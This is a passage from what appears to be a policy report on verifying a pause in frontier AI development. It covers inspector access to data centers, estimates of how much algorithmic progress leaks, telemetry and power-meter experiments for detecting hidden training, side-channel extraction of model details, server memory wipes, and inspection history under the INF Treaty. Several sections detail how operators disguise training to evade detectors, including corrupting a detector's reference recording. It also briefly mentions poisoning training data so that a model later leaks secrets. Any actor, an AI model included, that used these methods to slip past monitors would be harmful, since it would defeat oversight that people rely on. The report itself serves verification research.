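These limits do not apply to a portable drive. A person on site can walk out with a terabyte on a drive that fits in a pocket. The host can make this difficult by locking the racks, disabling unused ports, and encrypting the weights in storage, so that a stolen drive is useless without the key. It can also ban personal devices from the hall and search everyone who leaves. RAND's design for highly secure inference sites adds data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and divides the system into strictly separated parts.

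Inspectors' instruments need the same treatment, since almost any modern measuring device contains memory. The simplest rule would be to never let an instrument leave once it is inside. Inspectors could take its readings out on paper or through a channel that both sides check. Such rules are inconvenient, but they can work well against the theft of weights, because a thief needs either a physical object or a large, sustained data transfer, and guards can look for both.

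### Screens, conversations and documents

An inspector can leave with remembered ideas that a search at the exit, which would find a camera or a notebook, can't detect. RAND's companion study on algorithmic secrets covers this problem at length. For the study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in connection with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and interviewed eight people in more depth. The experts judged which attackers could use each route to a secret and whether the proposed defenses would stop them.

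The resulting list has 44 routes, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- obtaining knowledge from former employees
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets itself

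All but the last depend on what people can see, hear or remember. A glimpse of a screen is at most a step toward a larger operation to steal weights, but a diagram or a few lines of code may be enough to steal a method.

The experts worried most about conversation. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. A skilled questioner can start with published work and let the researcher fill in what it leaves out. Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable, since a competitor can then skip the failed experiments, and an engineer may see no harm in complaining about a failure. Documents are another route, because copies pile up in email attachments, draft conference papers and abandoned code repositories, often with weaker protection than the original.

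The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against state attackers. The study had only 20 participants, one of them an AI researcher, so it is better evidence of which routes exist than of how likely each one is.

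It also describes whole companies rather than data centers, and none of its 44 routes is specific to inspectors. It probably overstates the risk from a resident inspector, because most of the revealing screens and conversations are in research offices. A data hall is a noisy room full of locked cabinets, and researchers have little reason to go there. An inspector who works only in the data hall will meet technicians, guards and delivery drivers. The risk rises if researchers work in the same building, or if the inspector gets a desk at headquarters.

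Some methods are also too large to memorize, such as a complete training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An inspector would have to copy the code, and the device bans and searches that protect weights would help prevent that. But an inspector could remember the main idea, which is often the part that matters, and a capable rival may be able to rebuild the system after hearing it.

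### Controlling what an inspector sees and hears

The main way to protect methods is to keep the inspector from learning them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection that parallel RAND's levels for weights. At the second level, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third adds formal labels for documents, clear desks, limits on screen capture, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, companies soundproof rooms, put privacy filters on screens, search people leaving secure workspaces, and require two people to be present for access to the most sensitive material.

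Compartmentalization, which divides secrets so that each person sees only what their job requires, is part of every level from the second up. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas, and harder still on inspectors, who have good reason to go everywhere. A host could assign a different inspector to each compartment, or let one inspector check the cables and seals in all of them without seeing any screens. The second option is cheaper and should be enough for a pause in which sealed machines check the computations, because the inspector then doesn't need to read code.

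AI tools can bypass these arrangements. A coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase may reveal parts of it to a user who isn't allowed to open the files. If inspectors used an AI system to search a site's logs, the system would need the same restrictions as the inspectors.

Canary traps, one of RAND's fourth-level measures, would be awkward to use on inspectors. In a canary trap, a company gives each person slightly different false details, so that it can tell from a leaked version who leaked it. A host that deliberately misinforms an inspector may be breaking the agreement, and an inspector who discovers one false detail has reason to doubt the rest. The parties could allow canary traps for material that has no bearing on compliance, if they can agree on what that material is.

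### What a leaked method is worth

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Kaplan still considers computing power vital to AI research. Outsiders can't check the company's figures, but *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier piece by an outsider, also guesses that algorithms account for most of overall progress, at 60 to 80 percent.

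A rough calculation converts this into chips. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 25,000 chips need just under four months for 10^26 operations. RAND's companion study puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) at about sixfold. A thief who obtained everything a leading developer had learned in the past year could therefore train an equally good model in the same time with about 8,300 chips, or 4,200 on the higher estimate. During a pause, stealing the methods would help a covert project as much as smuggling in 17,000 to 21,000 chips, and would be much easier to conceal.

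The calculation overstates the value of some stolen methods, because they need large amounts of computing power to be useful. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. Better algorithms explain much of that difference, but the most effective ones worked best when training used a lot of computing power. A leak of such methods would help another large developer more than a small covert project.

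Secret methods also lose their value as others rediscover or surpass them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A pause that also stopped research would slow both rediscovery and improvement, so the secrets a company held when the pause began could stay valuable for an unusually long time. If the pause covered only large training runs, researchers elsewhere would keep catching up.

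Developers generally don't disclose how much computing power they use for training. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An inspector overseeing a permitted training run could work out the figure for that run without seeing any code, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the length of the run.

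McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. New methods would then first appear in a model's answers, in the data center, rather than in researchers' heads and offices. A site that runs only inference could be producing new training methods, and the archive of traffic kept for later replays would contain them. The sealed room would need to be as secure as a research laboratory, even if the pause allowed no training.

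### The four options in the AI 2040 plan

If methods are this hard to contain, governments could decide to let them leak. The AI Futures Project considers that possibility in Plan A, the centerpiece of its AI 2040 project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and slow its development. Each would need to see enough of the other's computing to verify the deal. The group compares four ways to arrange this and roughly estimates the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under the first three.

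| Option | Who sees the research | What may leave the site | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything is public | Everything except weights, some data and a few other sensitive items | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors inside a secure site | Approved reports, weights bound for inference sites, and people | 47% |
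| Algorithmic security | The same groups, living on site | Only weights bound for inference sites | 14% |
| Shut it all down | No large-scale research takes place | Not specified | None given |

The group recommends total research transparency, in which code, documentation and experiments are open to everyone, while a separate database that no human can read holds the weights and other protected items. All data leaving the research site would pass through a connection limited to about 1 megabyte per second and be copied to a public record. Methods would still spread freely, because the connection could carry 500 notes of 2,000 characters every second. Sending the full weights of a trillion-parameter model would use the entire connection for 12 days, or 17 hours if they were compressed 16 times. The speed limit would therefore work only if someone also checked the public record for disguised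 weights.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers work inside the secure boundary but go home afterward. Both governments approve the reports that leave and can black out parts of them. The group expects most leaks to come from people, because no filter can stop them from leaving with what they have learned. Its figure of 47 percent therefore covers researchers as well as auditors, and is a poor guide to how much the auditors alone would leak.

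Algorithmic security closes that gap by confining people. Neither researchers nor auditors may leave the site or send any information out, including reports, since someone could hide encoded weights in them. But the governments outside then learn almost nothing and have to rely on the judgment of the auditors inside. For a pause, a very narrow channel might be enough. An auditor who may send only a daily "yes" or "no" on whether the site complies transmits 365 bits a year, too little to describe a training method in any detail. Confinement still only delays the leak, because the auditors will eventually go home. That delay is enough if the methods are obsolete by then, but not if a pause has kept them valuable.

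The fourth option, a ban on large-scale AI research, comes closest to a full pause. Governments could enforce it through physical inspections and declarations of computing power, without digital access to anyone's algorithms. The group gives no leak estimate for this option because no new algorithms would emerge. But a company that stops training still has its existing recipes and checkpoints, and an inspector could still be induced to steal them.

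The three percentages are guesses, which the group itself calls very rough. It says its members are not security experts and invites experts to make better forecasts that specify a time period. Without a time period, it's unclear whether 47 percent would leak in a month or over ten years. The estimates are more useful for ranking the options. Keeping the research inside a boundary reduces the estimated leak by 20 percentage points, and keeping the people inside reduces it by another 33.

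### The case for accepting leaks

The AI Futures Project would accept the highest leak rate because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Governments have to decide which algorithms and experiments are too dangerous, and if the research is secret, the only experts who know it well work for the companies being regulated. Publication would let academics and competitors check those companies' safety arguments. It would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals see immediately. Outsiders could also look for hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model.

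The group also believes that protecting algorithmic secrets from the most capable states is extremely difficult. It would rather limit the discovery of new methods than try to keep them secret. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, supports the idea in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but acknowledges that the world's most powerful companies would lose most of their intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The employee expects governments to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditors.

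Publishing the methods is safe only if nobody can use them in secret, which is why Plan A relies on monitoring nearly all large collections of chips. Anthropic's figures raise doubts about whether such monitoring would be enough. The day after their release, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need so little computing power, unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous one, or may already be. Another user replied that the figures cover most of Anthropic's recent models but perhaps not the strongest, and that the danger depends on how much computing power the most harmful abilities require. Neither user had inside information, but backslashN's objection is still serious, because the algorithmic progress that makes secrets hard to keep also makes publishing them more dangerous.

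### How much risk an inspector adds

A developer's secrets are already at risk from its own staff, contractors, suppliers, and hackers. Whether to admit inspectors should depend on how much they add to that risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 employees know a certain training method, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 percent. If five inspectors also know the method and are each ten times as likely to leak it, the chance rises to 42 percent. If only 20 employees know the method, the same five inspectors raise the chance from 2 percent to almost 7. Inspectors therefore add proportionally much more risk to a closely guarded secret than to one that a company already shares widely.

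Frontier developers' defenses are at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which is not meant to stop a leading state's intelligence service. Such a service may be able to hack in whether or not there are inspectors. Once a company has reached the fifth level, using a disloyal inspector could be one of the few ways left to steal model weights. The security objection to inspectors is therefore weaker for today's sites than for the better-protected ones that developers hope to build.

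Inspectors also differ from staff in ways that a simple probability can't capture. An engineer handles the code every day, often alone, and knows which parts matter. The host knows from the start that an inspector is an outsider, so it can plan the route, provide an escort and cover the screens. It can't take these precautions with a spy it has unknowingly hired. But an inspector is allowed to ask questions and look into every room, which is why intelligence services have found the role useful in other fields. The host may also be unable to dismiss an inspector it distrusts.

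Some developers already give selected outsiders access to far more sensitive information than a pause would require inspectors to see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a large amount of confidential evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published report, because it said this evidence could help other developers, but the assessors could still remember it. In METR's first exercise inside a company, according to Planned Obsolescence, only one employee knew the details and spent three weeks hiding any reaction in meetings with a manager. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would go further and embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

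These arrangements show that a developer can consider it worthwhile to let outsiders learn its methods. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat an inspector from a rival state, whom it didn't choose and whose employer may want those methods. But a pause inspector needs to learn much less. Someone who checks seals, cables and deliveries, and never enters a research office, should add little to the risk of losing methods. With device bans and searches, they should also add little to the risk of losing weights.

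An inspector may add most to the risk by learning about the site's guards, routines and weak spots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations usually combine several methods, so an inspector could help a thief without taking anything. No search will find this knowledge, but the host can make it less useful by changing routines whenever an inspector leaves. Inspectors may also help the host by noticing a burglar while they watch every cable and delivery for signs of cheating.

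## Experiments: what monitoring data reveals and how well protective tools work

Plans for inspecting a data center depend on physical facts, such as whether power readings show that a model is being trained, or how long it takes to empty a server's memory. Researchers have started to measure these. They run known jobs on real chips, record what an inspector or a spy could record, and count how often they can tell what was running. The results hold for the chips, models and methods of disguising jobs that were tested. Most of the hardware experiments used a single chip, and none took place in a frontier developer's data center.

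### Telling training from inference

Early classifiers for recognizing AI jobs were tested on jobs that no one had a reason to disguise. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, cites one that was 95 percent accurate across ten model architectures, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. An operator breaking a pause commitment would have a reason to disguise its jobs.

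Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, included disguised training in their tests. Once a second, they read nine counters that Nvidia chips provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, about 117 chip-hours in all, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It mistook 3 percent of the other samples for training. At that rate, with 30-second samples, a chip that never trains would set off about 90 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to look for repeated alarms instead of investigating each one.

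Over five rounds, the two researchers invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round, and then tested it on families they had left out of its training data. Its accuracy averaged 95 percent on disguises whose designer had not studied the classifier, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the designer had. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it on machines with up to eight chips. But the operator's own software reads the counters, so the results hold only if tamper-proof hardware stops that software from returning false values.

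A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the chip applies corrections to the weights.

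Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, though it had not seen them before. It caught the fourth, which scatters small partial updates among inference work, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the update raised this to at least 98 percent. They expect this kind of check to need continuous on-site monitoring, which would suit a resident inspector.

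*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether a chip's current matches the work its operator has declared. The system learned only the current patterns of idling and inference on one H200, so it needed no examples of disguised training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

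The system's weak point is the reference recording. Kimpson found that when 90 seconds of training were included in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the system no longer detected training in the hardest-to-detect disguise. Nothing looked wrong afterward, and the system still flagged ordinary training when tested. An inspector would therefore have to make sure that the operator trains nothing while the verifier records the reference, and later test the system with well-disguised training.

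Detectors also transfer poorly to new data. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from the same type of chip. One detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also misclassified every sample of prompt processing as training. The other made few such errors but missed the run in which training was best hidden. A verifier who relied on either detector's accuracy in the original experiment would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the new recordings.

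### One meter for the whole site

Maintaining a probe on each of 10,000 chips would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. During training, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. When chips serve customers independently, their power fluctuations are out of step and partly cancel out. Across 10,000 chips, synchronized swings add up to 10,000 times the swing of one chip, while independent fluctuations add up to only about 100 times.

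In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent, because the averaging smoothed out the beat.

The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 percent of the runs. In a real but very small training experiment, the disguised run needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. A large battery could smooth the electrical load without slowing training. Kimpson and colleagues did not model one, but they suggest putting a second meter on the battery, because its charging would show the same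 repeating pattern.

The researchers had to simulate the site because operators do not share such measurements. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, may also have a regular rhythm and set off false alarms.

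Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, which is a problem for compute accounting because it needs an estimate of the site's total work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in which the energy per operation varied widely with the number format and the data. An operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

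In the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. Power meters are therefore reasonable for detecting large, synchronized training runs, but a poor basis for compute accounting unless the verifier can also rerun jobs.

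### What the same readings tell a spy

Other experiments cast doubt on Rahman and Tajdari's claim that their telemetry is privacy-preserving because it contains no weights, code or training data. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data center chip, about seven times a second for two minutes. From these recordings they identified a model's family with over 89 percent accuracy on average, and its number of layers and attention heads (two basic features of its architecture) with 100 percent accuracy.

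The classifier only had to choose among configurations it had already seen, so it could not have described a frontier developer's unfamiliar architecture. The language models in the experiment had at most about 3 billion weights. Still, the finding led Nvidia to advise switching telemetry off in security-sensitive uses, including confidential computing. That advice conflicts with Rahman and Tajdari's proposal, which depends on the same counters.

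A spy may not need access to the counters. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used a chip's electromagnetic signals to recover the complete architecture of neural networks from several meters away, even through walls. *Kraken* (2026) reports extracting some model weights at close range and, in an exploratory test, detecting signals from a language model a meter away through glass. The long-range attack targets only a small set of weights added to a public model, because a spy who wanted a proprietary model would have to recover all its weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering users' prompts and the model's answers, though from small devices outside data centers.

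Nobody has shown that these attacks work in a data hall, where thousands of chips give off signals at once and each may hold only part of a model. But an inspector could attempt one by carrying a radio receiver through the hall, without plugging it into anything, which is one more reason to ban personal devices.

Network traffic can give away what customers are discussing, even if it is encrypted. Chatbots usually send answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but not the size and timing of the packets. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, and mixed in as many as 11,716 unrelated questions. Their software then tried to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models it scored above 97 percent, on a scale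 where 100 means perfect separation. (The paper's summary says 98 percent, but only 13 models reach that mark in its table.)

The researchers also estimated that, for the same number of models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. The estimate extrapolates from one topic and single questions, so real traffic might be harder to sort. Padding the packets, sending several words at a time and adding decoy packets each lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points on GPT-4o mini, where such defenses worked unusually poorly. Sending several words at a time worked much better on most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added padding.

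### Coarser readings, later readings, and readings that stay on site

Finer power readings help the verifier and the spy, because the pattern of a chip's power draw depends both on whether it is training and on what model it is running. The parties can try to remove the information about the model by averaging the readings, delaying them, or analyzing them inside the data center.

Averaging power readings over just one second hides most of the repeating pattern that helps a verifier recognize training. Hourly readings still show whether a hall is busy. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a steady industrial load at that resolution, while inference varies with customers' requests. But an operator could imitate either pattern by filling quiet hours with other work. Averaging may not fully protect the host either. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that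 models also differed in average power and in how quickly they heated the chip, and slow readings might preserve those differences.

Adding up readings from many chips is a better compromise. It makes the work of any one chip harder to distinguish, but makes the repeating pattern that all the chips share during training clearer. A site-wide meter should therefore reveal less about individual customers than a probe on each chip, and still be useful for finding large training runs. The parties can also avoid taking readings more often than they need to. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced its input from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000.

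Delaying inspectors' access to monitoring data protects information that soon becomes outdated, such as a surge in demand or the start of a new project. It does little to protect a model's architecture, which a spy can still work out from a month-old recording. A month's delay also gives a cheater an extra month before inspectors can see evidence of the violation in the data.

On-site analysis removes the most data. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings contains about 50 million measurements, which their classifier reduces to a single label. If the verifier's computer stays in the building and sends out only an hourly "alarm" or "no alarm", it transmits 24 bits a day. The host would need to check that the computer sends nothing else, and the verifier would need to check that nobody has tampered with it. The table applies this reasoning to each type of reading.

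| Reading | What the verifier learns | What a spy could learn | Safe to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly power draw of the site | Whether the hall is idle or busy | Roughly how busy the company is | Probably |
| Site power, several times a second | Whether many chips are training together | How long each step of a permitted training run takes | Analyze on site |
| Power and temperature of each chip | Whether that chip is training | Features of the model's architecture | Analyze on site |
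| Raw current or electromagnetic signals | The same, with less reliance on the operator | Architecture, and possibly some weights or text | No |
| Hourly traffic total for each rack | Whether the rack keeps to its cap | How much business the site does | Probably |
| Size and timing of each packet | Little that the total doesn't show | What customers are discussing | No |
| Alarms from an on-site monitor | Whether to investigate | Very little, if the host controls the format | Yes |

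Nobody has published a serious attempt to extract secrets from hourly totals, so how much they reveal is uncertain. A developer should also consider the totals in combination, since power and traffic together might show how much computing each answer takes.

### Wiping a server's memory

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of the kind of memory wipe that Cankaya suggests. Amodo Design, a hardware company, also supplied the chips for Kimpson's experiment and for Gargiulo and Kulp's. In Amodo's wipe, the server fills its memory with numbers calculated from a short starting value. The verifier then requests the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A server that had discarded a number to make room for something else would have to recalculate it. In the version for main memory, this takes at least 65,536 steps, but the processor can complete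 only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

A faster hidden processor could close that gap, but Amodo Design expects honest answers to arrive in much less than a millisecond, which would allow a stricter time limit. The site must also wipe all connected machines at once, or the operator could move data from one to the next.

Using speeds measured on H200 hardware, Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one server tray with newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Including storage drives raises the estimate to about 24 hours, which is sometimes quoted as the time for a whole rack. The company got that figure by testing a single one-terabyte drive and scaling the result up to a system with 15 terabytes of storage. The drive slowed from an advertised 4,000 megabytes a second to an average of about 160. At the advertised speed, wiping 15 terabytes would take about an hour, so better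 drives, or writing to several at once, could greatly shorten the process. The company is also considering data centers that keep storage separate from the chips.

Amodo Design concludes that less than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes, should be unwipeable, though at least one reader took the results to mean that more than 100 terabytes remained unwiped. The company has so far come close to its figure only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory. One gibibyte could still hold a small model or a great many notes on training methods. The company has also corrected its published wipe times once, after leaving out part of the security requirement.

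For now, frequent wipes look practical for working memory but not for drives. An inspector could ask for a full wipe when a pause begins or before a server leaves the site and accept a day's interruption.

### Replay and zero-knowledge proofs

The most relevant tests of replay have yet to produce public results. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) announces the company's pilot, which combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200 chips. The article also describes Lucid Computing's adversarial testbed, made up of racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The red team's independence matters because both companies are developing the tools and urging governments to support them.

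Making AI software reproduce its outputs exactly, so that replay needs no tolerance for small differences, seems to slow it only slightly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly found the slowdown minimal in its training runs, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly put it at 5 percent. Neither result comes from a commercial service under inspection. A 5 percent slowdown would be like losing 5 percent of the chips, which is within Cankaya's limit of 10 percent of the hardware's cost but well above the 1 percent that Cankaya considers ideal.

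Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation. In one researcher's small test, proving that a model had produced a single token took over a million times as long as producing it. The test used tiny models and short inputs.

Even this overhead may be manageable if the site proves only a random sample of its tokens. Suppose it produces a trillion tokens a day and sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs. At a million-fold overhead, it could prove one token in a billion, or 1,000 a day. After three days, the verifier would have about 3,000 checks, which would make even rare falsification risky.

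That estimate may be too optimistic. Each token depends on the whole conversation before it, and if the proof also has to cover 10,000 earlier tokens, the site can produce only one proof every ten days. The researcher who ran the test replied that a proof could start from stored intermediate results that the operator had already committed to. It is unclear whether this would work at scale. Flaws in earlier proof systems have also let provers pass off false statements as proven, so a verifier would need to examine the proof software closely.

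### From one chip to a frontier site

False alarms are the most obvious problem with monitoring many chips. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They could raise the alarm threshold, but that would leave more room for hidden training. With a single site-wide meter, false alarms wouldn't multiply with the number of chips, but the meter's accuracy is known only from simulations.

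A commercial site also runs more varied workloads. Kimpson's reference covered three activities of one model with 168 million weights. A frontier developer may serve many models that are much larger and change its software often, and each change could require a new reference recording observed by an inspector. Nobody has measured how much work this would be.

The researchers who designed the disguises had limited time and were mostly testing their own detectors. A state could spend years on the problem. Cankaya points out that it could build a copy of the verification system, practice in secret, and then use only the methods that reliably worked. High detection rates in today's experiments are therefore weak evidence that monitoring would catch a determined state, although the cost of the known disguises suggests that hiding a large run would be expensive.

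A spying technique that works on one chip in a laboratory may fail in a crowded data hall, but a host can't safely assume that it will. Until someone tests this, developers have reason to keep detailed readings inside the building, though not to refuse the measurements altogether.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to put an external meter on a real training run that uses many chips, but they lack the hardware, which developers already have. A developer could settle much of the argument about power meters by recording power use during an ordinary training run and an ordinary week of serving customers, then letting outside researchers analyze both recordings on its premises.

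## Case histories: inspections that had to protect industrial and military secrets

Rival states have never stationed inspectors at each other's AI data centers, but they have done so at missile plants. International inspectors also regularly visit uranium and chemical plants with trade secrets. Treaty texts set out what the hosts agreed to show, and official histories and audits describe the disputes that followed. These documents cannot prove that inspectors took no secrets, because undetected leaks leave no record. The absence of recorded leaks is particularly weak evidence when the secret is an idea.

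### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles, and let each side keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. In July 1988 the first American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 600 miles from Moscow, and the first Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah.

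American inspectors had to determine whether the missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant were SS-20s, which the treaty banned, or SS-25s, which it allowed. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25. An inspector could tell them apart by counting the stages and measuring the second one, without learning how the motors or the guidance system worked.

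The SS-25 was among the most modern Soviet missiles, so the Soviets had a lot to protect, and the treaty kept the inspectors out of the factory. They lived beside the gate, patrolled the perimeter, and could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out. They had to let a vehicle go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside, but the missile stayed in the canister. Soviet officials examined the inspectors' equipment when it entered the country, and the inspectors needed permission for leisure trips, which were limited to 50 kilometers from the site.

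The treaty also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without permission from the side that had sent them. American inspectors could still tell Washington everything, so the Soviet Union could protect its secrets from its main rival only by limiting what inspectors could see and measure. A similar rule would do little to protect an AI developer whose inspectors came from a competing state.

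As many as 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, a defense company, because the US government wanted to keep its new inspection agency small. The rough equivalent in AI would be engineers from one developer guarding the gate of another. The arrangement at Votkinsk was less risky than it sounds because inspectors were confined to measuring railcars.

### The dispute over X-raying missiles

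The treaty allowed the Americans to make images of a missile inside its canister. They brought a very large X-ray machine called CargoScan, but needed Soviet approval of its technical documents and operating procedures before using it. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. Justin Lifflander, then an inspector, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried about how the X-rays might affect the solid fuel and which design details they might reveal. Soviet officials also raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, which could have preserved those details for later study.

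On March 1 a railcar left the factory with a missile inside. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets would not move it into the machine. It spent the next eight days under joint guard in a building in the American compound. The Soviet Defense Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries, and Lifflander remembers the Soviets asking, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay the bill, which had reached $27,000.

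On March 9 the plant announced that the railcar would leave without a scan. The American commander then used the right to look inside the canister, and the inspectors saw three stages with their flashlights. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, after manual checks and over American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested formally, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. In five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles.

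By then the Americans had spent 20 months at the gate without their most important instrument. Much of the delay came from the machine's complexity and from unfinished negotiations over its use, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the Soviets were also stalling. The agreement survived because it gave the inspectors a cruder check to fall back on. A pause agreement that relied on a sealed room for replays would also need a fallback, such as temporarily shutting down the disputed servers, in case the host objected to the equipment.

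The restrictions at Votkinsk seem to have worked. The inspectors could check the missiles that left the plant, and the official history reports no theft of missile designs. But the American inspection agency's own historian wrote that history, which covers only the first three years, and the agency would have had little reason to publicize any secrets Americans had collected. The history is therefore better evidence that inspections could run smoothly than that no secrets leaked.

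### A private company as host

At Magna, the host was a private company, Hercules. One of its plants had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987 and still made other motors. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the official history, calls it the only American defense plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection. The Soviet inspectors had to verify that no Pershing motors were leaving the plant, while Hercules and the US government wanted to protect its other work.

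The inspectors stayed outside a two-mile fence around the 185-acre site and watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through each week. Initially, they used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any cargo large enough to matter exceeded 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter, while American escorts watched. The Soviets could have installed an X-ray machine of their own but chose not to. Hercules trained every employee in the treaty and in security precautions, and the head of the American inspection agency praised its cooperation "after a difficult start".

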